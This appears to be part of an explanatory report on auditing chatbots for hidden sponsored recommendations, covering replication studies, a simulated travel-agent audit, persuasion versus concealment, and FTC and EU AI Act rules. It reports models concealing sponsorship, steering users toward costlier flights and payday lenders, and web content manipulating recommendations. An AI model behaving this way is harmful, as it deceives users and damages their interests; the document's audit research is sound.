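In another experiment, the user asked the assistant to book a specific flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. On average, the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, flight time or stops, so fact-checking would not have exposed the bias.

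### A short request that removed the effect

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their question. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

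| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| A request to act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| A request to disregard instructions that favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| A request for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| A request for a neutral table of all flights, then the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

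The last request almost eliminated the sponsored recommendations, but the table may not be the reason. The same request told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The instruction also worked because the model was given two flights that differed mainly in price. Someone who wants good headphones can't just ask for the cheapest pair, and a table won't help if the chatbot has already left out the best ones.

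Maier and colleagues also varied the commission the site would earn from GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations. For a user with $5,000, the model recommended the sponsored flight 71% of the time whether the commission was 1% or 20%. Across all the users they tested, changing the commission changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by nearly 80. In the original study, too, most models responded more consistently to the cost to the user than to the commission.

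An auditor who changed only the commission rate would therefore have found almost no bias in a model that often recommended the worse deal. The model may have responded to the instruction to favour sponsors but not to the size of the commission. A sound audit should also include runs with no sponsorship.

The replication also showed that the measurements depend heavily on the judge, the model that decides which flight each reply recommends. For the same replies from the open models, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with an open model and 71% with GPT-4o mini. In an early attempt, the open judge used up its word limit before producing a verdict, and the share came out at 4.7%. The effect of the added requests hardly depended on the judge, so comparisons between two versions with the same judge are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

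In one experiment, researchers did not need a judge to detect the recommendations. They told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, and had a user in financial trouble ask for advice. Wu and colleagues found that all the models they tested except Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time. Maier and colleagues searched the replies for the lenders' names and a few related phrases, and found matches in all 200 replies from the two OpenAI models. The search also wrongly counts replies that warn against such loans. Maier and colleagues estimate this error at under 2%, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to establish such a low figure.

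### An audit of a travel agent's sales messages

A travel site could also recommend the same holiday to everyone but describe it more temptingly when the commission is high. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) audits for this by having language models play both the travel agent and the traveller.

1. A model with instructions to maximise commission writes a message recommending a package of hotel and flights to a certain traveller.
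2. The software also fills in a plain template that gives only the price, the commission rate and any extras.
3. A second model reads each message as the traveller and rates how well the package seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, how risky the purchase seems and how urgent it feels.
4. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a decision to accept or reject the package.

The traveller accepts if the package's value minus its price, plus an adjustment for the message, reaches a set threshold. The adjustment is

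budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

and it can't exceed 5% of the budget in either direction. Take a traveller with $1,000 and a package that falls $20 short of the threshold. If the plain template scores 0.8 for trust and 0 for everything else, it adds $12 and the traveller declines. If the sales message also scores 0.6 for fit, it adds $30 and the traveller accepts.

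Liu compared the sales message with the template for 143 pairs of traveller and package. With a Qwen model as the traveller, the sales message led to 11 more acceptances, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. With a Llama model, it led to five more, or 3.50 points, which could have been chance. A larger test with 270 pairs gave a statistically significant difference of 2.96 points.

Liu suggests that a company could report the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions, but that wording overstates the result. The audit counts acceptances rather than recommendations, and it included only borderline cases in which a message could change the decision. It also doesn't test whether the agent chose the package because of its commission, since both messages recommend the same package. The travellers are simulated, and their decisions come from a formula Liu devised.

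The comparison also varies tone and writing quality along with the commercial incentive. A friendly, well-written message might win more acceptances than a bare template even if its author wanted only to help the traveller. To isolate the effect of the incentive, an auditor would compare messages from the same model with and without the instruction to maximise commission.

Only someone with access to a company's system can make that comparison on a real product. In all three studies, the researchers wrote the commercial instructions themselves, so the results show how models respond to such instructions but not whether any particular travel site uses them. A company could also train its model to favour sponsors, and an auditor who inspected or changed the system prompt would miss this. Outsiders can still ask a live chatbot the same question many times and look for products it favours without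 an obvious reason. But they can't test the chatbot without the payments, so they can't rule out that it would favour those products anyway.

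## How does measuring persuasion differ from detecting hidden recommendations?

Persuasion is an effect on people, so measuring it requires a comparison group. Concealment depends on whether someone had a commercial motive and whether the user knew about it, so it can exist even if every customer ignores the recommendation. An auditor can therefore prove that a chatbot favours sponsors without knowing whether this changes what customers buy.

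| | Measuring persuasion | Detecting hidden recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the conversation change what people think or do? | Was there a commercial motive that the user didn't know about? |
| Object examined | Groups of people | The answer, the system that wrote it and the deal behind it |
| Ground truth | What the same people would have done otherwise, which a randomly assigned comparison group stands in for | Whether someone paid and whether the user knew |
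| Data needed | Choices or ratings from both groups | Answers with known ads, records of payments and disclosures, or repeated runs with and without the incentive |
| Score | A difference in percentage points or standard deviations | Precision and recall, or a difference in how often the system recommends the product |
| Typical error | Crediting the chatbot with choices people would have made anyway | Flagging unpaid enthusiasm, or missing a paid recommendation that fits the request |

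Ground truth is hard to obtain in both tasks, but for different reasons. A persuasion study can only estimate the effect as an average over a group. For hidden recommendations, the ground truth is whether a publisher paid. Somebody at the company knows this, but outsiders usually can't see the contract.

Researchers test detectors on ads they have inserted themselves. In the 2024 study by Schmidt and colleagues, almost all the ads that the small specialised models missed were closely related to the search. One promoted PNC Virtual Wallet, a bank product, to someone who had searched for "pnc online".

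### Two bookshops

Suppose two online bookshops each use a chatbot to promote a novel whose publisher has paid them. Shop A labels the novel as sponsored, and Shop B hides the payment. Each shop randomly assigns 100 customers to a chatbot that promotes the novel and 100 to one that doesn't.

| | Chose the novel without promotion | Chose it with promotion | Effect | Customers knew about the payment |
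|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30 pp | Yes |
| Shop B | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0 pp | No |

A persuasion study ranks Shop A as the stronger influence, while a test for concealment flags only Shop B. Both results are correct, because Shop A influenced its customers more despite its label, and Shop B wasn't open with its customers even though it didn't sell more books.

Shop B's result also doesn't prove that the promotion influenced nobody. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Even if the average effect were exactly zero, the sales pitch could have persuaded ten customers to switch to the novel and put ten others off it.

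An ordinary ad detector would not sort the shops correctly either. It would probably flag Shop A's answer, because that answer contains an ad. To test for concealment, someone would also have to check whether the customer saw a label.

### When the answers are identical

Suppose two chatbots recommend the novel in exactly the same words, but a publisher paid for only one of the answers.

A detector that sees only the text can't distinguish the two answers. Suppose it examines 100 copies of the answer, 30 of them paid for. Flagging every copy would catch all the paid answers, but only 30% of the flags would be correct. Flagging half of the copies at random would catch about 15 paid answers and 35 unpaid ones, so still only about 30% of the flags would be correct. A more powerful model can't do better, because the text doesn't show whether the answer was paid for.

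A persuasion trial can't separate the answers either. Customers who read the same words and know nothing about the payment have no reason to react differently. If the two shops have similar customers, any difference in the measured effect is due to chance.

Only evidence about incentives can distinguish the two answers. This could be a contract, a record of payments, a system prompt that favours the publisher, or a counterfactual audit. But an audit describes the system's general behaviour and may not show what caused a single answer. In the earlier audit example, the chatbot recommended a product in 60 of 100 runs with payment and 45 of 100 without. If payment never makes a recommendation less likely, it caused about 15 of the 60, or a quarter, but the auditor can't tell which ones.

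If the chatbot would have recommended the novel every time without payment, an audit could find no difference, even though the publisher paid and the customer didn't know. This case counts as a hidden recommendation if the definition is based on undisclosed payment, but not if the payment must have changed the answer.

Looking for payments can also miss other commercial motives. Qiu and Mei point out that a company may favour its own products without outside payment. Outsiders may also manipulate a chatbot through the web pages or product descriptions it reads. They cite an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulated web content made a product 2.5 times more likely to appear among Bing's camera recommendations. An auditor would find no sign of this in the search company's contracts, because the company wasn't involved. Qiu and Mei therefore propose disclosure for paid advertising,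 competition law for companies that favour themselves, and better security against outsiders.

### What each method can borrow

Detection researchers could borrow random assignment. A shop testing its own chatbot could switch sponsorship on for a randomly chosen half of its conversations and record which half. Researchers could then train a detector on real examples instead of ads they had inserted themselves. The same data would show how much sponsorship changes the chatbot's recommendations and what customers buy.

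The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues came close to this design. But in a real shop the design needs the company's cooperation, and a company that hides its promotion is unlikely to cooperate unless a regulator can compel it to.

Persuasion studies can also show which of a detector's mistakes matter most. Suppose 100 shoppers see each of 100 hidden ads. Ninety of the ads are obvious, and each changes one purchase. The other ten are subtle, and each changes ten purchases. A detector that finds only the obvious ads has a recall of 90%, but those ads account for 90 of the 190 changed purchases, or 47%.

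Real ads might follow this pattern. Schmidt and colleagues cite marketing research that found ads within a text work better when closely connected to its content, and their own detectors mostly missed such ads. However, the chatbots in the book experiment sold less when they tried to hide their aim. Researchers would have to measure the effect of the missed ads to know how serious the misses are.

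Persuasion researchers could use detectors to check what participants read. A chatbot instructed to promote a book may not do so in every conversation, and a detector that marks the exact advertising text could show how often it did and in which words. The researchers would still need to keep conversations without advertising in their main analysis, because removing them would undo the random assignment. They could also report the chatbot's instructions and how much participants knew about them, since two chatbots can be equally persuasive even if only one discloses its aim.

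### Four separate measurements

A full assessment of a recommendation needs to measure its effect, its disclosure, its accuracy and whether it serves the user's interests. A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on another, as these invented cases show:

| Recommendation | Changed the choice | Payment disclosed | Statements true | Good for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled ad leads the buyer to a novel they love | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
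| A hidden ad praises the novel the buyer had already picked | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A labelled ad invents a literary prize for a dull novel | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An unpaid recommendation describes an expensive edition and leaves out an identical cheap one | Yes | Nobody paid | Yes | No |

If an assessor averaged the four into one score, a chatbot could make up for a hidden payment by getting the page count right.

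The user's interests are the hardest to measure, and sales figures are a poor substitute. In *TourMart*, Liu points out that a travel assistant can raise sales just as much by pushing an unsuitable holiday with a higher commission as by finding travellers a better one. The company's usual tests would record the same success in both cases. Better evidence would include the price of equivalent products, the number of returns, and whether customers make the same choice after seeing all the options. It is easy to compare two similar flights when one costs nearly twice as much, but harder to judge whether a novel suits someone, because that depends on their taste.

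Qiu and Mei note that commercial influence may also help people with little time by showing them relevant products. They describe a chatbot that advises someone to check reviews before buying, which could be neutral advice or a way to send customers to a particular review site.

Checking that a disclosure label exists is not enough, because someone who reads "Sponsored" still can't see the answer they would have received without the payment. They therefore don't know how much to trust the one they got. Qiu and Mei want users or auditors to be able to contest commercial influence, for example by opting out of it or reversing its effects. A shop could offer a button that regenerates the answer without the sponsor's influence.

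### The American test for disguised advertising

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) explains how the ban applies to ads that look like something else. An ad's format is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

1. It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about the ad's nature or source.
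2. This is likely to affect their decisions about the product or the ad. Lawyers call such information "material".

The FTC looks at the overall impression an ad gives. In one case from the 1990s, it took action against a bookseller whose mailed ads looked like a review torn from a magazine. Each carried a small, seemingly handwritten note that included the words "Try this. It works! J." Paid search results are probably closer to a chatbot's recommendations. The FTC reasons that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so it is deceptive not to disclose clearly that someone paid for a higher position.

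The FTC's staff guide for businesses adds that a disguised ad is deceptive even if all its claims about the product are true. One of its examples closely resembles the two identical answers. A magazine names a car the best hybrid in an article nobody paid for. The carmaker then pays to have a link to the unchanged article appear on another magazine's website. The paid link is an ad, though the article still isn't. If readers would think the second magazine's editors had chosen the link, hiding the payment is probably deceptive.

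Some hidden payments are allowed. In another example, a sunglasses maker pays to have characters in a video game wear its brand. The developer doesn't need to disclose the payment, because the game contains no factual claims about the sunglasses and players are unlikely to care whether the brand paid or a designer simply liked the sunglasses. Customers who ask a chatbot for advice have much more reason to care whether a brand paid.

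Persuasion still matters to the test because the deception must be material, but measuring its role requires a different experiment. Shop B compared promotion with no promotion. To test whether concealing the payment mattered, it would have to give everyone the same recommendation and randomly tell half of them about the payment. Suppose 20 of 100 people choose the novel when they aren't told and 8 of 100 when they are. Concealment would then have raised the share choosing it by 12 percentage points, even though the hidden promotion sold no more books than no promotion.

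The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone's purchase changed, because a likely effect is enough. Revealing the truth before the sale may not help a company, because it may already have broken the law if it used deception to get the customer's attention.

Both documents predate today's chatbots, but the guide and the FTC's announcement of the policy statement were still on the agency's website in the summer of 2026. The guide is informal advice, and a company that follows it can still face legal action.

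### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has a narrower ban, which also requires harm. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, break it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
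3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. They must noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. As in the American test, a likely effect can be enough. The company need not intend harm, and the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate people without being designed to.

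A label isn't a complete defence, because *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanation on the European Commission's website, also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. Under the recital, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion is open about its aims and based on relevant, accurate information, and it may appeal to emotions as well as reason.

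The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases of hidden selling. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Steering someone towards a mediocre novel is very unlikely to qualify. A chatbot that steers people in financial trouble towards ruinous loans would come much closer to meeting the requirement, and might also fall under a separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

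Applied to the two bookshops, the tests would probably work out like this:

| | FTC's test for disguised ads | AI Act's ban on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | People mistake an ad for independent content | A technique distorts decisions and causes harm |
| Does it require significant harm? | No | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Shop A (labelled, large effect) | Lawful if the label is clear and the claims are true | Outside the ban |
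| Shop B (hidden, no measured effect) | Deceptive if knowing about the payment would be likely to affect customers' decisions | Outside the ban, because the harm is too small |

Shop B could still break European consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise take, and it does not require significant harm. The guidelines also cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead, depending on how it is presented. For hidden sales recommendations, this directive may therefore matter more than the AI Act.

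The AI Act's ban has applied since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and authorities have to judge each case on its facts.

Sources disagree about when enforcement could begin. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2, 2026, while *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives August 2, 2025. Both dates have now passed. The Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action in roughly the first year of the bans. In its May 2026 report, the Commission wrote that most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they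 had little experience applying it.

The EU added two bans in a regulation published on July 24, 2026, and they take effect on December 2, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that they cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Neither ban concerns persuasion or advertising.
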